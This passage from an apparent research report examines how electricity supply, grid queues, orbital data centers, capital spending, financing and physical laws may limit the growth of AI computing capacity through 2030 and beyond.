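The IEA's central projection is much lower than the trend. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimated that all data centers, including those that do no AI work, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. It projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030 and that use at AI-focused sites would triple. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI-optimized facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

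Tripling in five years means growing 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency rises 1.3-fold a year, AI computing capacity could then grow only about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now. The IEA attributes its low figure to shortages of advanced packaging, memory and power equipment, which it expects to last for years.

The projection may well be too low. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 50% in 2025, twice as fast as the IEA expects it to grow from now on. The IEA also tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are finished.

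Epoch AI is more optimistic about supply. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. If the United States had half of the 30 GW at the end of 2025, its power capacity would have to grow only 1.46-fold a year to reach 100 GW five years later. With the usual efficiency gains, that would let computing capacity grow 1.9-fold a year, so even the high forecast leaves too little power for 2.5-fold annual growth through 2030.

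Todd Buchholz, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, expects the electricity needed for each unit of intelligence to keep falling. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. But total use still rose, because people gave AI more tasks and harder ones. Video generation, reasoning and agent work can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* adds that cheaper answers can raise total electricity use if demand responds strongly to price.

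### Power for a single training run

In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Their report, *Scaling Intelligence*, starts from the growth in training compute and divides out two things that reduce the power needed:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

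Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 4- to 5-fold a year and efficiency to rise 26–40% a year. Longer training runs need less power for the same compute, but many already lasted more than 100 days, and companies do not want to wait too long for a new model. Epoch AI therefore expected run length to grow only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%. With values near the middle of these ranges, power grows about 2.9-fold a year (4.5 / (1.33 × 1.15)), compared with 2.2-fold historically.

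The largest training runs drew somewhat more than 100 megawatts (MW) in 2025. If demand grew 2.2-fold a year from 120 MW in the middle of that year, it would reach about 4 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2030. If it grew 2.9-fold a year, it would reach about 14 GW. This is a forecast of demand, and Epoch AI warned that so much power might not be available by 2030, especially at the upper end.

Sites now under construction fall short of even the lower end. The largest in operation, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a pace that would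 bring it to about 3,600 MW by that quarter. However, Epoch AI lists only projects that have broken ground, and developers can now take a site from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger one could still appear.

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done across multiple campuses. A 10 GW run would probably need more than one power source anyway, since the largest US power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW. Splitting a run means each site needs a smaller power connection, but the total electricity needed stays the same.

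### What delays supply

A developer who wants a grid connection must wait while the grid operator studies whether existing lines, substations and power plants can handle the new load. If they can't, someone has to build more. Power lines take the longest because they cross many owners' land and need many permits. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that renewable power plants take one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centers, while transmission work can take three to five times longer.

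Power equipment is scarce too. A site that takes power from a high-voltage line needs large transformers to lower the voltage, and manufacturers make the biggest ones to order. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and turbine makers are short of blades. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays for turbines, transformers, grid connections and new lines on a scale that runs to six years.

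Cooling uses part of a site's power. Epoch AI assumes that facilities run by companies like Google and Amazon need 1.2 times the power their computing hardware uses, and that other facilities need 1.4 times. An operator that went from 1.4 to 1.2 could run 17% more hardware on the same connection, but this is a one-time gain. Cooling gets harder as chips get denser. By 2027, a rack the size of a refrigerator may draw as much power as 65 households at their peak. Air can't carry that much heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips instead.

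AI data centers are also hard for a grid to supply. Their servers' load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, for example when thousands of chips stop calculating at the same time to exchange results. Operators are adding batteries to smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centers to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Local opposition can also delay data centers. Google recently had to stop work on two in Finland after protests led to an environmental review, and permit delays have left a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. Some complaints are well supported. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's first Colossus data center after the company installed gas turbines there. The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic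 and Midwestern states to data centers, but the IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data center growth and prices.

Project Jupiter in New Mexico ran into several of these problems at once. Its developers planned to burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but state regulators blocked the pipeline that would have supplied the gas. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company from liability when events beyond its control stop it from meeting a contract. Epoch AI's November list, where the site appears as OpenAI Stargate New Mexico, has it reaching 1,750 MW in 2028, which now looks optimistic.

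### Why queues overstate demand

In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 GW to 125 GW in less than a year, mostly because of data centers, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. The country's peak demand is only about 45 GW, based on figures in IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would also need far more power than their grids can support at peak.

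A queue this long is to be expected when a place in it is valuable but costs little. Developers apply before they have customers or financing, and often ask for more power than they need. They may also apply in several places for one project. Suppose ten developers each intend to build one 500 MW site, and each applies at four locations. The queue then holds 20 GW, but the real demand is 5 GW. If all ten are competing for the same two tenants, each of whom needs one site, the real demand is 1 GW.

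Planned capacity can exceed what gets built even when developers are honest, because a developer who waits for certainty may lose the chance to connect to the grid. Almost half of the planned US capacity belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column that The Week summarizes. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term.

Regulators are trying to make speculative applications more expensive. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed commitment fees and milestones that require developers to show financial and commercial readiness. A Texas law from 2025 requires large customers to pay for connection studies and to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. If these rules work, the queues will shrink, perhaps sharply, even if companies still want to build the same amount of computing capacity.

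Removing weak projects from the queues would help the serious ones, but they would still face some wait. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, storage and large users, are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term.

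### Whether buyers can pay their way past the grid

Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to power its data centers. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity too, even at a high price.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity an H100 uses over five years costs a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price, so tripling the price of electricity would add $6,000. Leaving the chip unused for the first of those five years would waste a fifth of its value, also $6,000. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to three times the normal price for electricity to avoid a one-year wait. This is why xAI trucked in gas turbines for its first Colossus site and had 140 MW running in 122 days.

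Electricity did not stop the buildout in 2026. The largest site passed 1 GW, and Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. But most of that growth relied on power that developers had arranged earlier, and on-site gas has contributed less than the announcements suggest. Tom's Hardware puts the on-site power planned or under construction in the US at about 180 GW. The IEA's satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15–27 GW of data centers by 2030, equal to 8–15% of the US total.

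On the 1.92-fold trend, AI would need 28 GW of new capacity in 2026. All the on-site gas power that the IEA expects by 2030 would cover about one year of growth at that rate, and growth in later years would require much more.

A site that runs on its own gas generators without a grid connection also needs spare ones, because it has no other plants to rely on when a turbine breaks or its load swings. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site uses. For 20 GW of data centers, that means 26 to 34 GW of generators, which are already in short supply. One company can get a turbine sooner by paying more, but it takes that turbine from another buyer.

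Solar power avoids the turbine shortage but needs a lot of equipment. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a site that uses 1 GW around the clock needs at least 4 GW of panels. It also needs about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours without useful sun. A cloudy week would require much more, so most such sites would keep gas generators as backup. Nuclear power will take longer. Data center operators' agreements with small-reactor developers have grown from 25 GW to 45 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but few of those reactors are likely to run before the 2030s.

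Flexible use is the cheapest of these options. Grids are built to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that US grids could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times. That cut is equivalent to a full shutdown for 22 hours a year, which is far less computing time than a data center loses by waiting a year for a grid connection.

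Even an extra 76 GW, added to the 15 GW that US AI sites needed at the end of 2025, would sustain the present growth of 1.92-fold a year only until about October 2028. Using that power also depends on utilities trusting data centers to switch off when asked, and on the new sites being near the spare capacity. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

His argument is convincing for the next year or two and for the richest buyers. It is much weaker support for 2.5-fold annual growth through 2030, because turbine and transformer factories cannot double their output every year, even when customers have the money to buy more.

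### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers in orbit, where they would not need power from the grid. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites that carry its TPU chips and exchange data by laser. Google's example cluster has 81 satellites, all within a kilometer of its center. The startup Starcloud has proposed a single 5 GW structure with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometers on a side.

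The main advantage of putting data centers in orbit is sunlight. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, and it is almost continuous in an orbit that follows the line between day and night. On the ground, night, clouds and the angle of the sun reduce the average to around 200 watts per square meter at a good site. A panel in orbit therefore collects about seven times as much energy and hardly needs batteries. Generating 1 GW in orbit takes 3.3 square kilometers of panels that convert 22% of the light.

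Cooling a data center in orbit is difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates εσT⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67×10^-8 and ε, a measure of how well the surface radiates, can be about 0.9. At 300 K, a flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds about 830 watts per square meter, so 1 GW needs 1.2 square kilometers of radiator. Running the radiator at 330 K cuts the area by about a third. Heat absorbed from the Earth and the Sun increases the area needed somewhat. The radiators would still be smaller than the solar panels, so cooling doesn't rule out orbital data centers, but it adds weight.

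The weight of orbital data centers matters because of launch costs. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 GW annually. At that ratio, each kilowatt requires launching 10 kilograms. On the ground, supplying a kilowatt for five years costs about $3,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

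| Launch price | Launch cost per kilowatt at 100 kW per tonne | At 50 kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 per kg, often quoted for Falcon Heavy | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $200 per kg, Google's projection for the mid-2030s | $2,000 | $4,000 |

At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost roughly as much as electricity on the ground. Today it costs at least four times as much, and the table leaves out the price of the satellites. But buyers might pay extra to avoid a long wait. An H100 costs about $43,000 per kilowatt, so leaving one idle for a year wastes $8,600 per kilowatt. If launch were the only cost, sending the chips to orbit at $1,500 per kilogram would be worthwhile if the wait on the ground were longer than about 21 months. This estimate leaves out repairs, which would be nearly impossible, and the time needed to develop and build the satellites.

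The number of launches is a bigger problem for any forecast ending in 2030. At Musk's figure, 1 GW weighs 10,000 tonnes, which would take 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Adding 100 GW a year would take 27 flights a day. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025, and each carried far less than 100 tonnes.

Tests have been tiny by comparison. Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025 and trained a very small language model on it. One H100 uses less than a millionth of the power of the New Carlisle site. Google fired protons at its TPUs to imitate radiation in space. The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, but it showed irregularities only at nearly three times the dose that Google expects over five years in orbit. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, mainly to test the chips and the laser links.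 Even if the prototypes work perfectly, orbital computing is unlikely to supply more than a small fraction of AI's power this decade.

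## How much money can be spent on hardware

Electricity adds little to the cost of owning an AI chip, so data centers spend most of their budgets on hardware and the buildings that house it. These budgets have grown so fast that the largest technology companies now spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses bring in.

### More money and cheaper computing

Performance per dollar is rising about 49% a year, so spending has to grow about 70% a year for AI computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Spending has kept up that pace. Epoch AI found from company accounts that capital expenditure (what companies pay for buildings and equipment) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year between early 2023 and early 2026.

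On a logarithmic scale, about 57% of the growth in capacity came from higher spending and 43% from cheaper computing. The close match between actual and required spending is partly a coincidence, because capital expenditure also covers things like Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's range for the annual growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%. Spending's share would be 66% at the low end of that range and 45% at the high end. If budgets had stayed flat, the capacity sold would have grown only about 1.5-fold a year.

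Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the performance growth of the largest AI supercomputers. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* summarizes *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019, while hardware cost and power use doubled each year. Performance per dollar therefore rose only 1.25-fold a year. If these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

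The power projection still looks accurate. The leading system would need 2.25 GW in June 2028 if the trend continues, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach 2.26 GW at about that time. The projected cost looks low, though it may not include the buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, so 9 GW would cost about $340 billion.

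### What companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. FactSet (2026) expected capex at these four companies and Oracle to exceed $690 billion in their 2026 financial years, up more than 80%, which implies roughly $380 billion in 2025.

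In October the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they had planned in January. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

The companies have so far described their 2027 plans mostly without figures. Bank of America expects capex of up to $1.163 trillion that year (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*), and in June JPMorgan forecast more than $1.1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Either amount would be 50–60% above October's plans for 2026, which is somewhat slower growth than the recent trend. But these forecasts may also be too low, since Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). They may also leave out SpaceX, which plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278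 billion in 2027. Including SpaceX in both years of the Bank of America comparison would raise growth to about 76%.

AI developers' own spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Developers spend much of this money renting hardware that other companies bought, so adding it to those companies' capex would count the same chips twice.

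### When spending would outgrow the economy

If spending grows faster than the economy, its share of output rises every year:

share after t years = share today × (yearly growth factor of spending ÷ yearly growth factor of output)^t

In May 2026, Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The calculation assumes that spending reaches that level at the end of 2026, when world output is about $120 trillion and growing 5% a year, including inflation. AI spending therefore starts at 0.8% of world output. The second column assumes that performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year.

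| Growth in spending per year | Growth in capacity sold per year | 1% of world output | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | Mid-2027 | Early 2033 | Early 2038 |
| 1.7-fold (recent trend) | 2.5-fold | Mid-2027 | Late 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| 2.7-fold | 4-fold | Early 2027 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Starting from half the share would delay each date on the middle row by about 17 months.

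If AI capital spending continued on its recent trend, it would be about $33 trillion a year when it reached 20% of world output. Total world investment, including houses, roads, power plants and chip factories, is roughly a quarter of output, so AI would have to account for most of it. A 5% share is easier to imagine, but it would still mean spending over $7 trillion a year by late 2030.

Computing capacity would keep growing even after hardware spending stopped rising as a share of economic output. If spending grew only as fast as output, at 5% a year, the capacity sold would still grow about 1.6-fold a year as long as performance per dollar kept improving at its recent pace.

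Past investment booms suggest that investment in a single technology can briefly reach several percent of a country's output. Railway investment in Britain peaked at roughly 7% of national output in 1847 and fell by more than half within three years. American telecom companies invested around 1% of US output at their peak in 2000. Epoch AI found that investment in computing infrastructure had doubled to 1.4% of US output by the first quarter of 2026, so it has probably passed the telecom peak. If this investment grew 70% a year while the US economy grew 5%, it would reach the British railways' 7% in mid-2029.

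The railway comparison makes AI investment look more durable than it is. Britain kept its railways when the investment stopped because track lasts for decades. AI chips may be worth replacing after about five years, so a company that stopped buying them would soon have outdated hardware.

### When companies run out of their own cash

Companies will probably run short of cash long before AI spending reaches 20% of world output. A company's free cash flow is its operating cash flow, the cash it generates before investing, minus its capital expenditure (capex). When free cash flow is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep investing.

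In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' quarterly accounts. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capital spending about 70%, so if these trends continued, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different point moved that date one quarter earlier or later, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter.

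The third-quarter results fit the prediction. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, gives these figures:

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI's trends crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | Around June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
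| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Together, the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they brought in. Cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends implied, though a single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change.

All four are still very profitable, because they subtract the cost of equipment from their profits gradually, as depreciation. If capex grows 70% a year and equipment lasts five years, a year's depreciation is only about 45% of that year's capex. Depreciation would therefore keep rising for several years after spending leveled off, and would cut into profits.

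The shortfall looks manageable for 2027. Bank of America expects it to be about $163 billion, and the five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. But if both trends continued, the companies would need outside money for about 28% of their capex by late 2027 and 48%, or over $1 trillion a year, by late 2028.

The four companies have already started to rely on outside funding. FactSet found that new debt rose from 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Alphabet arranged to sell almost $85 billion of shares in June, and Meta is looking to raise $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors have become less enthusiastic, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value around their third-quarter results.

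### Whether lenders will fill the gap

Campbell Hutcheson argued in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute in the near term. His test case is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt for the buildout.

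The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward repaying the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The gap is partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Another $15.2 billion is for data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the company leasing them defaults.

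Hutcheson is convincing about the near term, since lenders made much of this commitment before Anthropic's revenue took off. But suppliers back all but about 9% of the debt, so the case is stronger evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom and Google than in AI developers. That backing also has limits. The lenders and Broadcom want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028, and the computing systems alone could cost nearly $700 billion at the first deal's price. A slump in AI would also reduce the suppliers' sales just when they had to cover their customers' debts.

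Smaller companies find money harder to get. The Information reported on a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, and described capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. These companies would benefit from cheaper finance, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but CoreWeave did lose $709 million in a recent quarter. Lenders may have plenty of money for projects with a rich guarantor and much less for the rest.

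### Whether suppliers count the same customers twice

Lenders and chipmakers also need to know how much demand there is. At an event held by the news outlet Semafor on November 16, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that many chipmakers were planning production while "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Altman still expected long-term demand to grow and was worried mainly about timing.

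In 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), Altman explains that for a long time there was essentially one chip supplier, so anyone planning wafer capacity could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need. Now there are several suppliers. If OpenAI wants 1 GW of chips and three suppliers each expect to win the order, the factories that make their wafers see demand for 3 GW. Grid operators have the same problem with developers who apply for power in several places.

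Altman's warning is somewhat more credible because OpenAI, as a buyer, would benefit from a glut. But he may also have been negotiating, since the warning reminds suppliers that they are competing for his orders.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also says demand exceeds supply, and the memory maker Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its shipments in its 2027 financial year. These reports may count some of the same demand twice, because some of Micron's customers are chip designers who may be relying on the same few AI developers. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from developers it supports financially. Its agreement with OpenAI covers about 12 GW through 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is roughly $460 billion of data centers, about nine times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 ($50 billion).

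### Whether AI could enlarge the economy that pays for it

The table of dates assumes that world output grows 5% a year. AI could raise that rate, so that the same spending takes a smaller share of output, but the effect would have to be enormous to sustain the recent trend. If output grew 10% a year, AI capex growing at 70% would reach 20% of output only about eight months later than in the table. If output grew 30% a year, far faster than it ever has, capex would reach that share in late 2038. To keep the share constant, output would also have to grow 70% a year.

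A slower buildout needs much less from AI, but somebody still has to pay for it. A one-gigawatt data center would need to bring in about $10 billion a year to recover its $38 billion cost in five years, earn a 10% return on the money still tied up in it, and cover annual operating costs, which Epoch AI estimates at $0.9 billion. A trillion dollars of capex buys about 26 GW, so each year's spending at that level has to generate about $270 billion of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue passed $47 billion a year in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Cloud companies also have many other customers, and the required revenue is somewhat lower because buildings last longer than five years.

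Revenue from customers outside the AI industry would be the best early evidence that AI can pay for its own growth, particularly if those customers' profits rose too. Loans from chip suppliers that AI developers spend on those suppliers' chips would not count. A sustained acceleration in productivity outside the AI industry would be much stronger evidence than overall economic growth, because building a data center adds to measured output even if nobody ever uses it profitably. If lenders financed AI developers at low interest rates without a supplier's guarantee, that would show they expected the revenue to last.

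The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled in the year to the third quarter. But some AI revenue replaces older revenue. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that AI answers have hurt the profitability of Google Search, which helps pay for Google's data centers. Operating cash flow at the five largest spenders, which includes both effects, was growing about a third as fast as their capital spending through early 2026.

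## The outermost limits set by physics, the Earth and the Sun

Even if money, factories and power plants were no obstacle, computing would still give off heat, need energy and run on matter that obeys quantum mechanics. Each of these limits how much computing is possible, and the lowest limit is about eight orders of magnitude above what the world's AI chips can do now.

### The heat the Earth can shed

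A chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, it has to get warmer. *GATE* turns this into a limit by multiplying the efficiency of the best possible chips by the heat that computing could add:

5×10^15 FLOP per joule × 5×10^22 joules a year ≈ 2×10^38 FLOP a year

The efficiency is the estimated ceiling for CMOS chips doing 4-bit arithmetic. The exact product is 2.5×10^38, but other parts of the model use a ceiling rounded down to 4×10^15. The energy is 1% of the model's estimate for what the Earth radiates. It is about 100 times the world's current total energy use and over 400 times its electricity generation.

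Averaged over its whole surface, the Earth absorbs and radiates about 240 watts per square meter, so 1% is 2.4 watts. *GATE* gives a higher figure, 3.1 watts, because its rough calculation treats the Earth as a perfect radiator at 300 K. Computing at this limit would warm the planet nearly as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added to the air since preindustrial times, which trap roughly 3.5 watts per square meter. Climate scientists expect about 3°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 4 watts per square meter, so the chips' heat alone would add around 2°C.

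The 1% is a judgment about how much warming people would accept, so it could be too high or too low. The limit also applies best to nuclear power and power beamed from space, which both add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. A panel floating on dark ocean adds almost no heat, though one on pale desert sand can add about as much heat as the electricity it produces. Solar-powered computing could therefore exceed the limit, but even at sunny sites, generating 5×10^22 joules a year would take about 36 million square kilometers of panels, an area larger than Africa.

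*GATE* allows a range from 8.6×10^34 to 5×10^41 FLOP a year. The low end combines the lowest estimate of CMOS efficiency with the energy the whole world uses today. The high end combines the highest estimate with 100% of the Earth's energy budget. The high end is implausible because that much added heat would raise the average temperature by about 50°C, before any feedbacks.

### The Sun's whole output

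The Sun emits 3.8×10^26 watts, about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures all of the Sun's output, could power CMOS chips performing 1.8×10^42 FLOP/s at their efficiency ceiling of 4.7×10^15 FLOP per joule.

At the Landauer limit, the same power would support more computation. Erasing a bit at 290 K takes at least 2.8×10^-21 joules, so the Sun could power 1.4×10^47 erasures a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives about 10^47, assuming the structure is 90% efficient. If a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 erasures, the total is between 5×10^43 and 5×10^45 FLOP/s.

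A colder sphere could do more computation, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) calculates that a very large sphere, near the lowest temperature it could reach, would perform 10^49 logical operations a second. But a sphere has to radiate all the energy it absorbs, and a colder surface radiates less energy per unit of area, so a sphere running at 3 K would need a radius more than 15,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

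Matter would run out before sunlight did. According to Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a shell one centimeter thick at the Earth's distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Moving a piece of the shell twice as far from the Sun cuts the light it catches to a quarter, while the lower temperature makes each joule only 1.4 times as useful. Wright concludes that limited matter is generally best used in a small, hot sphere. He also corrects the 2020 calculation by including a missing factor of 4/3, because radiation carries away more entropy than the simple formula allows.

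Some writers have proposed nesting several shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds little or no advantage in this for computation. Every erased bit adds entropy that the outermost shell has to radiate, so erasing bits in the inner shells reduces the number that the outermost shell can erase.

The Landauer limit assumes that computers have to erase bits. This is the assumption most likely to fail, since reversible computers could avoid most erasures. Building the sphere around the Sun is a much bigger problem. Wright estimates that the solar panels now in Earth orbit cover very roughly 0.1 square kilometers, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

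### What a kilogram of matter can compute

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. To perform an operation, a system has to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. The Margolus–Levitin bound says how long this takes for a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible level:

shortest time per operation = h/(4E), so operations per second ≤ 4E/h

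Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10^-34 joule-seconds. E is the energy the machine contains, whereas the Landauer limit concerns the energy it turns into heat. One joule allows up to 6×10^33 operations per second for as long as the machine contains it. Dividing the energy among more circuits doesn't raise the total, because each circuit then runs proportionally more slowly.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram, one-liter computer. By E = mc², it contains 9×10^16 joules, so it can perform at most 5.4×10^50 operations per second. In the 1960s, Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, or 1.4×10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. He based it on the energy-time uncertainty relation, but the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that physicists have largely disputed that treatment.

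Memory has a ceiling too. The Bekenstein bound limits the information inside a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

bits ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2), where ħ = h/2π

For a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6×10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate, which counts the states that hot radiation could occupy in that volume, is only 2×10^31 bits. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 4×10^16 bits, about five petabytes, and it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

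Lloyd's computer shows why such limits are loose. To use all its energy, it would have to convert its entire mass into radiation at over half a billion degrees, and he compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to expel its errors as heat. Even with less than one error in ten billion operations, it would need a power supply of 4×10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Real computers leave nearly all their energy in the mass of their atoms, and they use huge numbers of electrons for each bit because doing so makes the computers reliable and easier to manufacture.

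By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could still perform 10^40 operations per second if each of its about 10^25 atomic nuclei stored a bit that changed 10^15 times a second. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, since reading 10^23 bits at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

Physicists disagree about whether energy alone limits computing speed. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) describes theoretical systems whose speed relative to their energy can become arbitrarily high over a long enough computation. He argues that a real bound also needs limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast it can transmit that information. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives tighter limits than Lloyd's for the one-liter computer, by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation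 and nine for serial. For the computer made of ordinary matter, the serial limit falls only from 10^40 to 10^39 operations a second. The difference doesn't affect engineers, because their machines are far slower than either figure.

### The accelerating universe

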